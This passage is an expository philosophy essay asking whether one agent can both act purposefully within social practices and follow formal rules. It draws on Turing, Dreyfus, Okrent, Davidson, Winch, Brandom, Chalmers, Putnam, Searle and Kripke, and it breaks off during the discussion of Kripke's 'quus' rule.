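# Can one agent both act purposefully in a social practice and follow formal rules?

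## The question and the dispute it comes from

Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers have argued about whether a computer that runs a program could also have beliefs, purposes and other states of mind. Part of the argument concerns how we describe machines. When a driverless car stops at a red light, an engineer can describe what happened as a series of instructions: the processor compared numbers from a camera with numbers in its memory and, because of the result, sent a signal to the brakes. A passenger might say instead that the car was trying to get to the station and stopped because one ought to stop at red. Only the passenger's description mentions a purpose and a proper way to drive. Can both descriptions be true of the same car?

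Most people would accept the passenger's remark as a convenient way of talking, but it is harder to say whether such a remark could be literally true of a machine that also fits the engineer's account. The philosopher Mark Okrent (1996), in *Why the Mind Isn't a Program*, argued that it could. He contrasted "acting purposefully as one should given a set of social practices" (the practice description) with "acting in accordance with a set of rules for manipulating formal symbols" (the program description). The practice description is more demanding because it applies only to an agent that generally does what it should *because* it should, which excludes a car whose engine happens to cut out at every red light.

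### The terms

The English mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) gives a plain account of a program that is still a good one. It describes a digital computer as having a store that holds information, an executive unit that performs single operations, and a control that makes the machine carry out its instructions in the right order. A program is a table of these instructions. Turing's sample instruction was the number 6809430217. The final 17 specifies the operation, here addition, and the other digits specify two positions in the store. The machine adds the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and puts the result back in position 4302. Other instructions make the next step depend on what the store contains. For instance, the machine may go to a different instruction if a certain position holds a zero.

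The sample instruction adds the numbers the same way whether they stand for wages, temperatures or anything else. A formal symbol is a mark that a machine handles this way, by its form alone. Hubert Dreyfus (1972) wrote in *What Computers Can't Do* that a computer's symbols "can stand for anything".

A program need not guarantee an answer. Bernard Williams, reviewing Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books in 1973, distinguished an algorithm, which is certain to produce the required result eventually, from a program that searches "heuristically" by trying routines that look promising. A machine running the second kind of program can be described as following a program just as accurately, because its program and earlier states still determine what it does next, even though it may seem from the outside to be proceeding tentatively.

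Beliefs, desires and actions are about something or directed at something, which is not obviously true of a number in a computer's memory. Philosophers call this feature intentionality. A belief that the light is red is about the light, and a wish to be at the station is directed at arriving there, even if the car breaks down on the way. Intentionality is puzzling because it looks like a relation between a thinker and a thing, yet the thing need not exist. One can believe that unicorns are mammals although there are no unicorns. Intentionality need not involve words either. Wrathall and Kelly, in *Existential Phenomenology and Cognitive Science*, give the examples of sitting in a chair and writing with a pen. These actions are directed at the chair or the pen, and a person can do them well or badly, though no sentence quite captures what doing them well amounts to.

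Okrent uses the word "intention" more broadly than ordinary English does. Ordinarily, an intention is a purpose with which someone acts, as when a driver intends to turn left. Okrent uses the word for any state or act that has intentionality, so the driver's belief that the road is clear is also an intention. When he asks whether a computer could have intentions, he uses the word in this broad sense, and he treats the question as the same as whether a computer could think.

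Last, a social norm is a standard of correct conduct that a community's practice sets. An agent's own aims are a different sort of standard. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road at night may serve all her own aims, but she has still driven incorrectly by the community's standard.

### Turing on rules and laws

Readers remember Turing's paper mainly for its test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing also answered nine objections to the idea of a thinking machine, and Dreyfus and Okrent both drew on his answer to the eighth.

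The objection starts from the premise that no set of rules could cover what a person should do in every circumstance. Turing agreed, and thought it impossible to provide rules of conduct for every eventuality, "even those arising from traffic lights". Suppose a driver's rule is to stop at red and go at green, and a fault makes both lights show together. She may decide that it is safest to stop, but that decision may cause a further difficulty later, and she will have no rule for that either.

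He rejected the next step, the conclusion that people are not machines. As he roughly reconstructed it, the reasoning was that a man with a complete set of rules for regulating his life would be no better than a machine, and that since there is no such set of rules, men cannot be machines. This is a fallacy. The same form of argument would show that a trout in a lake is dry, because every fish in the sea is wet and the trout is not in the sea.

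Turing suspected that people found the argument attractive because they confused two kinds of regularity. A rule of conduct is a precept, such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can be conscious of and act on. A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to a human body, such as that a man will squeak if you pinch him. The argument's logic improves if laws of behaviour replace rules of conduct, because Turing accepted that any machine obeys such laws. But the premise that there are no complete laws of behaviour is then hard to defend, because only scientific observation could find them, and no amount of fruitless searching would entitle us to say that there are none.

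Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using 1,000 units of storage, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number the machine had not yet received. The program fixed every reply, but an observer might watch for years without discovering how. This is good evidence that failing to find a law tells us little about whether one exists. Dreyfus objected that it gives no evidence that human behaviour follows laws somebody could write down as a program.

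### Dreyfus's case against the digital computer

Dreyfus restated Turing's distinction as one between what a person *should* do and what the person *would* do. He asked why, if nobody can list the first, we should be so confident that somebody could list the second. He objected that the phrase "laws of behaviour" is ambiguous. Human bodies are physical objects, and in principle a computer could solve the equations that describe a nervous system. But planes and boats also obey laws in that sense, and a computer could simulate them too. Researchers in artificial intelligence needed much stronger rules, which take in information about the lights, the road and the other drivers and reach a decision by logical operations. A machine that solved equations for the nervous system would be processing information about chemistry and electricity, which is not the information the driver is using. Dreyfus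 concluded that the success of physics gives no support to the idea that rules of the stronger kind exist.

That only shifted the burden of proof. To find a positive reason to doubt that such rules exist, Hubert Dreyfus turned to phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience from the standpoint of the person who has it, and above all to the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger described the human world as a network of equipment in which each item refers to other items and ultimately to human purposes. One of his examples was a car's direction signal, which makes sense only within the whole system of vehicles and traffic regulations. People outside the car use the signal as much as the driver does, by giving way or stopping. Dreyfus argued that people are always already in such a situation and see what matters in it, whereas a computer has to start from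 facts that nobody has yet placed in any situation. He was criticizing the approach that he and his brother Stuart described as the search for primitive elements and logical relations, in a person or a computer, that mirror the primitive objects and relations making up the world.

Dreyfus's doubts were about digital computers in particular. He saw no reason in principle why one could not build an artificial embodied agent out of components sufficiently like those of a human being. He made the empirical judgement that further significant progress with digital computers was "extremely unlikely". He also argued on philosophical grounds that a complete set of formal rules for intelligent behaviour was impossible unless certain improbable empirical assumptions turned out to be true. One can think the empirical judgement was a poor forecast about the research of 1972 and still take the philosophical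 argument seriously. Dreyfus stood by his case in later editions, including the 1992 edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do*.

Williams thought that Dreyfus had left the issue open. Some of the abilities on Dreyfus's list, such as telling the essential from the inessential, are part of solving a complex problem, and Dreyfus had not shown that a machine could not have them. Others are kinds of experience, as when the parts of a problem seem to turn round and arrange themselves. A machine may well be incapable of such experience, but Dreyfus had not shown that it would need it. Williams suggested looking for fragments of intelligence that one might reproduce separately. Dreyfus answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that intelligence "is not a piecemeal affair". He wrote that a program that is clever about toy blocks but has no concept of giving, needing or wanting would be less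 intelligent than a calculating idiot. Such concepts, he argued, are so thoroughly connected with the rest of human life that it "may well be impossible" to spell them out for a digital computer.

The words "may well be" make the claim tentative. Both men also shifted between asking what thinking requires and asking what a programmer could get a machine to do. Okrent's contribution was to separate these two questions.

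### Okrent's two questions

Okrent's paper appeared in the spring 1996 issue of The Electronic Journal of Analytic Philosophy, alongside an article by Dreyfus. As Wrathall and Kelly explain in their introduction to the issue, Dreyfus was by then using his account of skill to support neural-network models, arguing that these need not appeal to rules and representations. Okrent addressed the older and more general claim about machines that manipulate symbols. He agreed with Dreyfus that Heidegger had set out conditions on thinking, roughly that a thinker acts for ends and uses tools as the practices of its society require, but he did not accept that these conditions count against computers.

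His reason was that there were two questions. The constitutive question is what it *is* to have intentions, and the factual question is which things actually have them. Okrent used Heidegger's labels, calling the first "ontological" and the second "ontic".

If having a mind is running the right program, both questions are settled. John Searle, a critic of this proposal, summarised it in The New York Review of Books as the view that minds "are simply very complex digital computer programs", and he reported that it was fairly widely held in cognitive science. On this view, running the right program is enough for a machine to have a mind.

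A "no", by contrast, would mean that having intentions does not consist in running a program, but a machine that runs a program might still have intentions. Similarly, being a banknote does not consist in having a certain chemical composition. A forgery could match a genuine note molecule for molecule and still be a forgery, because what makes a note genuine is that the right authority issued it. But genuine notes do have a chemical composition, so the failure of the chemical definition does not show that a piece of paper cannot be money.

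The banknote example does not show that any machine both runs a program and thinks. Being square also does not consist in being round, yet nothing can be both. So answering "no" to the constitutive question does not settle the factual question either way. Okrent held that to settle it, one needs at least an account of what thinking is and must know whether something that runs a program could also satisfy that account.

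He based his own "no" partly on Turing's concession about the traffic lights. If having a mind involves doing what one should, and no rules cover what one should do in every case, then no set of formal rules could specify what it is to have a mind. A machine running formal rules could still generally do what it should by the standards of some social practice.

Archana Barua (2003), in *Husserl, Heidegger and the Intentionality Question*, compared the two positions and sided with Okrent, agreeing that nothing in Heidegger rules out a computer that meets his conditions. This supports a reading of Heidegger but does not show that such a computer exists. Barua also treated the issue as depending largely on whether anyone could formalise the causal laws behind purposeful behaviour. Okrent was more cautious on this point, and thought that a machine might reproduce a person's physical movements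 exactly and still lack intentions if its social surroundings were different.

Okrent concluded that no program could define what it is to have intentions. But a digital computer running a program might still have them, because the practice description and the program description are logically independent and one agent's behaviour might satisfy both. He thought the only way to find out is to try to build such a machine or to look for a set of rules that adequately captures our own behaviour, which already satisfies the practice description.

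## What it is to act purposefully in a social practice

To say that our own behaviour satisfies the practice description is to say four things about us:

1. We act for ends.
2. In pursuing those ends, we use things as people ought to use them.
3. In general, we do what our social practices require.
4. We do it because they require it.

Okrent took these conditions from Heidegger, who called the way of living they describe "being-in-the-world". The words "in general" leave room for error, since a carpenter who bends the odd nail is still doing carpentry. They also mean that the description applies to an agent over time, not to a single movement. Okrent started with the whole agent because an agent can't have one intentional state without having many others. Jane can't believe that a gun is loaded unless she believes many other things, and without those beliefs she could hardly hope to avoid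 getting shot. So Heidegger asked what sort of thing could have all of these states together.

Okrent argued that these conditions are necessary for having intentions (in his broad sense). But when he turned to machines, he treated whether a machine could generally do what it should as the same question as whether it could have intentions. That follows only if the conditions are also sufficient, which his argument does not show. Searle, who thinks that nothing has a mind without consciousness, could accept all four conditions and still say that something is missing.

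### The hammer and the light switch

Okrent's main example is a hammer. If I put a hammer on a pile of papers to stop them blowing away, I may get what I want. But I have still used the hammer incorrectly, even if nobody minds, because a hammer is for driving nails. That standard of correctness can't come from my aims, since the hammer served those well. It can't come from what the object can do either, because a hammer with a broken head is still a hammer, though it will never drive a nail, and a stone that drives nails rather well is not a hammer. On Heidegger's view, something is a hammer because there is a correct way to use it.

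That correct way depends on the hammer's place in Heidegger's network of equipment. Hammers are for driving nails, nails are for fastening boards, and the boards strengthen the frame of a house. Heidegger thought that the whole network comes before any item in it, and no individual user sets it up. The correct way to use a hammer is the way "one" uses it, in the sense that one drives on the left in Britain.

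The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave another account in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001). For Davidson, a person who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude" (a desire or other favourable attitude) towards actions of a certain kind and believes that this action is of that kind. For example, a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson held that the man has done only one thing, which we can describe in several ways, and that his reason explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. Okrent's claim about computers also relies on the idea that a single event can have several descriptions, only some of which reveal a purpose. Davidson later used this idea to argue that no strict laws connect the mental with the physical.

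Okrent drew out what this implies about "should". I should flip the switch if I want the light on and flipping the switch will turn it on. To believe that flipping the switch will turn on the light is, roughly, to be in a state in which I should flip the switch if I also want the light on. Davidson assumed that people mostly do what would satisfy their desires, and that when they don't, we can often find a belief that makes sense of what they did. Flipping the switch is useless if the bulb has blown, but it is still rational for someone who thinks the bulb works. So on Davidson's view an action can fail to meet a standard, but all such standards depend on the agent's own desires and beliefs and on the facts. An action that is an effective means to one of my ends can be wrong only if it gets in the way of another of my ends, so by this standard there is nothing wrong with the paperweight.

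Davidson has a possible reply, which Okrent's paper doesn't discuss. His list of pro attitudes includes "social conventions", in so far as we can treat these as an agent's attitudes towards actions of a certain kind. Someone who uses a hammer on nails because that is how one uses a hammer therefore has a reason in Davidson's sense. But a driver who runs a red light on an empty road has driven incorrectly even if she has no favourable attitude towards the traffic laws. Davidson's account can explain why a person who respects a convention acts as she does, but not what makes this driver's behaviour incorrect. Since these are different things to explain, one could accept both Davidson's account of why people act and Heidegger's account of the standards that apply to them.

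### The house that never exists

Many philosophers would say that Heidegger has the order of explanation backwards. Searle and Jerry Fodor, who defended a computational theory of the mind, disagree about much else, but both hold that an action is directed at something only because the inner states that cause it are directed at something. On their view, a man's hammering is an attempt to build a house because he wants a house and believes that hammering will help to produce one. If they are right, we should look for intentionality inside the agent first, and the social practice is at best secondary.

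Okrent defended Heidegger's order of explanation by returning to the puzzle of how anyone can be related to something that doesn't exist, such as a house. The usual solution puts a representation between the thinker and the house. The representation exists in the thinker's mind, but the possible house it represents need not exist. Okrent objected that this solution rests entirely on the word "represents", and that we now have to explain how a representation, rather than a person, could be directed at a house that doesn't exist.

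We understand the case of action somewhat better. Suppose a builder's client goes bankrupt when the frame is half up, and nobody ever finishes the house. The builder was still building a house, and he did so by working with real boards, nails and saws. According to Okrent's Heidegger, his movements counted as housebuilding because of how they fitted together, how they affected the things around him, and how they conformed to his society's norms for using tools to build houses. None of these is a relation to a nonexistent house. Heidegger hoped to explain beliefs and other states by their connections with such actions.

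Ordinary grammar gives some support for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes the philosopher Michael Thompson's observation that "I made a salad" implies that there was a salad at some point, while "I was making a salad" does not, since I may have been interrupted. If you ask me why I am chopping nuts, I can answer "I'm making a salad", which explains the chopping by the larger action it is part of, without mentioning a desire. Thompson argued that we use even "I want to make a salad" to say how far along the action is, not to name a psychological state that causes it.

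But I could make exactly the same cuts for a nut roast, so the cuts alone don't make it true that I am making a salad. Okrent can appeal to the other things I do, such as slicing the persimmons next. But if the phone interrupts me after the first nut, I do nothing else, and the difference between making a salad and making a nut roast has to lie in what I would have done without the interruption. Presumably something about me explains why I would have done it, and a defender of Fodor will say that it is my intention to make a salad. Okrent can accept that there is an inner state here, as long as he denies that it was already about salads before it had any connection with making them.

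In *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, Marie McGinn retells an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. A man watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, the formula n² + n − 1 occurs to him, and he says that he can go on. The formula's coming to mind can't be the same thing as his understanding the series, because it might have come to mind by accident, and he might have no idea what to do with it. It is a sign of understanding only in the right circumstances, for instance if he has learnt algebra and used such formulas before. In the same way, a picture of a house in a builder's head would not by itself make his hammering an attempt to build a house.

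This counts against the view that representations have their content on their own, but few defenders of representations need to hold that view. Okrent himself claimed only that it is rational to look for another account of intentionality until someone has told us what being a representation consists in. By 1996, philosophers such as Ruth Millikan had been trying to do that for more than a decade by appealing to biological functions. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Rational Animals* explains, a function can involve something that has not happened, since a bee's sting has a function even if the bee never uses it. If that approach works, representations can be directed at what doesn't exist, and Heidegger's argument for putting action first is much weaker.

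Okrent says that we can understand the builder's aim through real relations among real things, provided that we describe these relations in terms of purposes and norms. A critic may reply that the phrase "in order to" is no clearer than the word "represents", so Okrent also needs to explain what it is to act for an end.

### Tigers, lions and candle flames

A hunting tiger acts for an end if anything does, and tigers typically don't use tools to hunt. If the practice description states what is necessary for having any intentions, the tiger has none. Okrent saw this problem in 1996 and explained it by saying that Heidegger probably thought that genuine intentionality requires language, and that words, like tools, have a correct use that doesn't depend on what the speaker is trying to achieve. For example, if I shout "Fire!" when there isn't one to get you to leave the room, I have misused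 the word even if you leave.

This may explain why Heidegger insisted on tools, but the argument from the unfinished house does not support that requirement. It solved the puzzle by appeal to goal-directed dealings with real things. The tiger has those, and it can stalk a deer that has already gone. So the argument is a reason to think that anything with intentions must act for ends, but not that it must use tools or belong to a society.

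Okrent's later work accepts that animals without tools or language can have intentions. *Rational Animals* (2007) argues for this at length, and *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons* (Okrent 2010) summarises the argument by comparing a lion with an iron bar. The bar rusts whenever there is water vapour in the air, so it responds to water more reliably than a lion responds to buffalo. Okrent holds that we nevertheless say the lion perceives things, and the bar does not, because the lion's responses serve a goal. When she is hunting and the buffalo is upwind, she crouches in the high grass. When it is downwind, she may start to circle round it, and when she is asleep or not hungry she does neither. She can also get the buffalo's position wrong, so her behaviour is explained by where she perceives the buffalo to be, together with what she wants. And if someone has poisoned the meat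 in front of her, she wants to eat the meat without wanting to eat the poison.

On the account in *Rational Animals*, a lion has beliefs and desires but does not use hammers or follow traffic laws. The review of the book notes that this is a major difference from Heidegger, and that tools and social roles appear only towards the end. On this account, something can have intentions without satisfying the practice description. The practice description is then best taken as an account of intentionality like ours, and showing that a machine does not satisfy it would not show that the machine has no intentions.

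But the lion example works only if we can say what a goal is. We can't identify a goal from results alone, because an agent can act for an end and fail to bring it about, and can bring something about without acting for it, as the man at the light switch did when he alerted the prowler. In *Nature and Normativity* (2018), Okrent began with the fact that living things keep themselves going. An organism adjusts what it does when its surroundings change, within limits, so as to stay alive, and for this reason there are right and wrong ways for it to act. In a review of the book, Justin Garson objected that a candle flame also changes its behaviour and goes on burning when you blow on it gently, but there is no right or wrong way for a flame to act. He also objected that if a mouse always defecates after eating cheese, accounts of this type seem to imply that behaviour directed at eating the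 cheese is also directed at defecating.

Some philosophers deal with such cases by saying that whether a system has goals depends on how people choose to explain it. Garson pointed out that Okrent can't say this, because Okrent wants to use goals to explain how there can be people who give explanations. In his later work, Okrent distinguishes a lion from a flame by saying that an agent with beliefs and desires acts flexibly in new conditions and can correct its own mistakes, and a flame does neither. But he defines a mistake by reference to the agent's goals, so this doesn't help if his account already counts the flame as having goals. Tying goals to life would also seem to imply that a computer that doesn't have to keep itself alive has no goals, whatever program it runs. The 1996 paper doesn't restrict goals in this way.

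### Mistakes and the people who correct them

A lion makes a mistake if she crouches where the buffalo can see her, because she is then less likely to eat. It is a mistake even if no other lion disapproves. Is a person who uses a hammer as a paperweight making a different kind of mistake?

The British philosopher Peter Winch, in *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), argued that following a rule is "logically inseparable from the notion of making a mistake". If whatever I do counts as following the rule, I am not following a rule. Winch also thought that to decide whether someone is following a rule, we must consider how other people react to her actions as well as the actions themselves.

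A woman who has lived alone all her life and cracks nuts with a particular stone can fail, because the stone may split or the nut may roll away. But if she one day uses the stone to hold down some leaves, nothing seems to make this use incorrect. Even if she had decided to keep the stone for nuts, it would be up to her whether she had broken her rule or changed it. So she meets the condition about ends and can make the lion's sort of mistake, but she has no social norms. A shipwrecked sailor who keeps a calendar and forgets a day, by contrast, has the date wrong by the standard of the community that taught him to count days, even if nobody ever finds out. An agent must have a place in a practice to be subject to its norms, but other people need not be present all the time.

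The woman's case also shows that we can accept what Winch said about mistakes without concluding that every mistake needs a society. Philip Pettit's *Winch's double-edged idea of a social science* (2000) divides Winch's book in a similar way. Pettit found Winch's claims about how we understand individuals persuasive, but he thought that only some of the claims about societies and their institutions were sound and that none was well established.

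A community can't set every standard by stating a rule. Any rule can be applied in more than one way, and if people needed a further rule to tell them which way was correct, they would need another rule for applying that one, and so on. A standard also can't simply be what most people do. We can call some parents bad only because the norms of parenting apply to them too, and some communities have ideals that hardly anyone lives up to.

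Robert Brandom argues in *Making It Explicit* (1994) that norms come from how people treat one another's behaviour. As Okrent explains it, people can correct some actions and encourage others before anyone can state the rule, and the pattern of these responses determines what is correct. A full member of the community acts in line with the pattern because others have corrected her, and she corrects others in the same way. Okrent had already drawn on Brandom in 1996, when he said that being a tool is a "normative status". A hammer is a tool, as a banknote is money, partly because of how people treat it.

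Okrent accepted that something like this must be right, but he thought that Brandom had not explained what it is to reward or punish. If a punishment is any response that makes a behaviour less frequent, then whatever people do after all the rewards and punishments accords with the community's norms, because it is by definition the product of the community's responses. Nobody could ever make a mistake, though Winch said a rule must allow for mistakes. If instead punishing someone means taking away her rights or giving her special obligations, then the explanation of norms relies on norms, since rights and obligations are norms themselves.

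Okrent proposes that a punishment has to give someone something she wants to avoid. An attempt to punish can therefore fail, because the punisher may be wrong about what the other person wants. A father may send his son to his room for shouting without realising that the boy would rather be there, and the boy may shout all the more afterwards. The father has failed to punish him but has still treated the shouting as wrong. So what the community counts as correct can differ from what its members end up doing. The proposal also implies that only agents with goals can have social norms, since they must want things and act on what they think others want. Brandom could reply that we should not expect to explain norms without using any normative words. That is reasonable if he only wants to say what a social norm is, but it doesn't explain how creatures without norms could have come to have them.

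According to Garson, Okrent later argued that baboons also have social norms, such as those for dominant and non-dominant females. He thought people were special in that our norms often specify both an end and a method. A carpenter, for example, ought to make things out of wood and do it in the established way. If she discovers a faster method that breaks with convention, the two requirements conflict, and her society has to decide what a good carpenter now does.

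### Doing something because one should

The last of the four conditions rules out a person who does the right thing by accident. Okrent imagined acting lovingly towards his teenage daughter, despite provocation, because he is her parent and parents ought to act that way. Another father might behave the same way only because he happened to be in a good mood, so he would not meet the condition.

Davidson pointed out a gap of this kind: a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. A driver approaching a turn may know that he ought to signal and that he can do so by raising his arm, yet raise it to wave to a friend. Davidson argued that the man's reason for signaling explains his action only if it caused him to raise his arm. Okrent's Heidegger can't simply adopt this account, because Davidson's reasons are beliefs and attitudes, which Heidegger wanted to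 explain through action. Nor can he say that the norm itself caused the movement, since a norm is not an event.

The driver might act because he should by having the rule in mind and obeying it, as a learner does when she recites the steps to herself. But if every case were like this, we would again need rules for applying rules. Nor does this fit skilled behaviour very well. The review of *Rational Animals* gives the example of a tennis player who returns a ball swiftly and flexibly without inferring anything about her opponent's state of mind. An experienced driver seems to stop at a red light in much the same way.

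A better suggestion is that if the driver acts as he does because he was taught and corrected, then he acts because he should. This excludes the father in a good mood, but it includes some people we might want to exclude. Someone who stops at red lights only when she can see a police car may do so entirely because she has been fined before. She is avoiding another fine, and doesn't otherwise care that one ought to stop.

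An agent responds to a norm if it does something partly because it should. In Okrent's 2018 book, as Garson describes it, this explanation is supported if the agent would have adjusted its behaviour had something else been the right thing to do. Okrent developed this idea for organisms and their needs, but we can try it on social norms as well. A British driver who takes her car to France changes to the right-hand side of the road, but a car engine that cuts out at every red light will go on doing so after the law has made red the signal to go. We can therefore tell the two apart by watching what they do, without first settling what goes on inside them, though this leaves open whether a machine that follows a program could act because it should.

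Such a test may not distinguish following a norm from copying other people. A driver who merely copies the cars around her will also change sides in France, and she will break the speed limit wherever most people break it. To find out whether she is responding to the norm or to the other drivers, we would have to look at cases where what most drivers do differs from what the norm requires. Even there her behaviour may not settle the matter, because when all the drivers speed, it may be unclear whether they are violating their community's norm or the norm has changed.

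## What it is to follow formal rules

Formal rules raise much the same difficulty as the driver who merely copies the cars around her. Two things can behave exactly as a rule says even though the rule helps to produce the behaviour of only one. So we need to know what it takes to satisfy the program description, and whether even a rock can satisfy it, as some philosophers have argued.

### Planets, schoolboys and stored instructions

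The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English that allow exactly the same sentences, one modelled on old Latin textbooks and the other more streamlined. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. In Quine's terms, each grammar *fits* the speech of all the boys, because it correctly describes what they say, but it *guides* only the boys who learnt it, because learning it caused them to speak as they do. Both grammars also fit the speech of native English speakers, but neither guides them.

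Something can fit a rule without being guided by it. Dreyfus wrote that planets aren't solving differential equations as they orbit the sun, although such equations describe their paths. In another of his examples, a cyclist may keep his balance just by shifting his weight when he starts to fall. We can express what he achieves as a rule: wind along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of your speed. The rule describes successful riding but not what goes on in the cyclist's brain.

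Quine held that a rule guides a person only if she knows it and can state it. He was suspicious of an intermediate idea, which he found in the work of the linguist Noam Chomsky, that native speakers unconsciously have one particular grammar in mind. If two grammars allow the same sentences, what could a speaker do to show which one was guiding her? King writes in *Quine and Chomsky* that most philosophers think Chomsky answered this challenge adequately, but King disagrees.

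The question is easier to answer for a computer that stores its program, because an engineer can change the stored instructions. If the engineer replaces the final 17 in Turing's sample instruction with the code for a different operation, the machine does something different with the same two numbers. The stored instruction therefore helps to cause the behaviour, and in that sense it guides the machine, even if the machine can't state it.

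But a machine can follow formal rules without having them written down inside it. In a mechanical adding machine, a gear turns the next gear by one tooth when a column passes nine. Nothing in the machine represents the rule for carrying, but the machine follows it by going through the steps. A planet's motion fits the equations for its orbit, but the planet doesn't go through the steps of solving them. A computer that predicts the orbit multiplies, stores and compares numbers in a certain order, and the planet has no parts that go through a corresponding series of changes.

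### Implementation

Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a program it runs *implementation*. David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), defined it for finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a finite number of states. A table specifies the automaton. Each line has the form (I, S) → (S′, O), which means that when the automaton is in state S and receives input I, it goes into state S′ and produces output O.

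A physical system implements the automaton if its physical states, inputs and outputs can be mapped onto the formal ones so that every line of the table holds. For each line, being in a state that maps to S and receiving an input that maps to I must *cause* the system to go into a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O.

The rule table for a bedside lamp with a single button has two states, lit and unlit, and four lines. A press changes the state, and without a press the state stays the same. If the lamp is unlit and nobody touches it all night, it stays unlit, and so does a second lamp with a jammed button. Both lamps went through the same states, but only the working lamp implements the table, because only that lamp would have lit up if somebody had pressed its button. Implementation therefore depends partly on how a system would have responded to inputs it never received.

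The definition doesn't specify which mapping to use. Computers consist largely of logic gates, small circuits that take in one or more voltages and put out another voltage. In one kind of gate, the output is high only when both inputs are high.

| First input | Second input | Output | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
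| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high means 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high means 0, the output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes OR. No measurement of the circuit could show that it is really an AND gate, because both descriptions fit every voltage.

People choose how to label the gate's voltages, but the circuit's behavior then determines whether a description of what it computes is true. Suppose we want the gate to compute "exactly one of the inputs is 1". The output would have to be 1 on two lines of the table and 0 on the other two. But one line of this gate's table always has a different output from the other three, even if we choose a separate code for each wire, so no labeling makes the gate compute that function.

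### Rocks and walls

In 1988 the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that implementation is far easier than this, claiming to prove that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. If he was right, the program description is true of every such system, and Okrent's claim that a purposeful agent might also satisfy it is true but trivial.

Putnam assumed that a rock is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because signals from its surroundings affect it all the time. This lets us match its states between 12:00 and 12:07 to those of an automaton that alternates between states A and B. We call being in any of the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes "a", and being in any of the states from the other three minutes "b". The rock then goes through abababa, and if we map a to A and b to B, it has done what the automaton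 does. The same method works for any automaton that takes no input, if we group the rock's states as the automaton's table requires.

Chalmers objected that the rock is like the lamp with the jammed button. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state that was on neither list. And if the automaton's table has lines that didn't come up in those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them. Putnam showed only that the rock matches a *trace* of the automaton, the states that it goes through on one run. Chalmers didn't rely on the objection that "a" is an absurdly artificial state, because he doubted that anyone could draw an objective line between natural and artificial states that would support it.

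Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument. Suppose the rock contains something that works as a clock, going reliably through a series of states whatever happens outside, and something that works as a dial, which can have many settings and stays where one puts it. Any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because their states follow one another in a line until they start to repeat, and nothing outside them can change the sequence.

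It is harder for a physical system to count trivially as implementing an automaton with inputs, but Chalmers found that adding inputs doesn't solve the problem completely. Suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then answers 0 in either case. If we give the simple machine a dial and a device that records all its inputs, then by the definition it also implements the complicated one, a result Chalmers called "quite counterintuitive". His solution was to require that the automaton's states have parts, like the squares on a chessboard, and that each part correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The table must then specify how each part changes depending on the others, and the physical regions must affect one another in the same way.

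A system can still meet Chalmers's definition without really following the rules, but only if each of its parts contains a record of all the others. A system with three parts would triple in size at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers admitted that his definition should exclude even these impossibly large systems, but he left open how to do this.

Searle reached a conclusion similar to Putnam's with a shorter argument. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* starts from the point that programs are defined purely by the form of their symbols. In The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics" and that just about anything can be a digital computer. His best-known example is a wall that, under the right interpretation, runs the word processor WordStar. Chalmers replied that even if we could match the wall's states to WordStar's,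 the wall would almost certainly not do what WordStar would have done if someone had pressed a different key.

I think Searle's slogan is right about the AND gate, because nothing physical makes a high voltage a 1. But I think it is wrong about the wall, because whether something has a pattern of causes and effects that matches WordStar's table is a physical question, and walls have no such pattern. Chalmers likewise conceded that an observer may choose among the several automata that a system implements, but he said it is an objective question whether the system implements any particular one.

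In a later reply, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Mark Bishop (2002) defended only the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton's run. Chalmers mentioned a reason, taken from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, to think that a trace is enough for consciousness. It seems that blocking a connection in someone's brain that she isn't using couldn't change what she is experiencing now. But a trace isn't enough for a program, because an instruction such as "if this position holds a zero, go to line 40" is part of the program even on a day when the position never holds a zero. The practice description also depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, since the driver who takes her car to France would have stayed on the left if she had gone to Ireland.

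### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a different problem, which applies to a good computer as much as to a rock. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he defined a rule called "quus". If both numbers are less than 57, quus gives the same answer as plus. Otherwise the answer is 5. Suppose I have never added a number as large as 57. Everything I have done when adding fits both plus and quus, so what makes it true that I meant plus?

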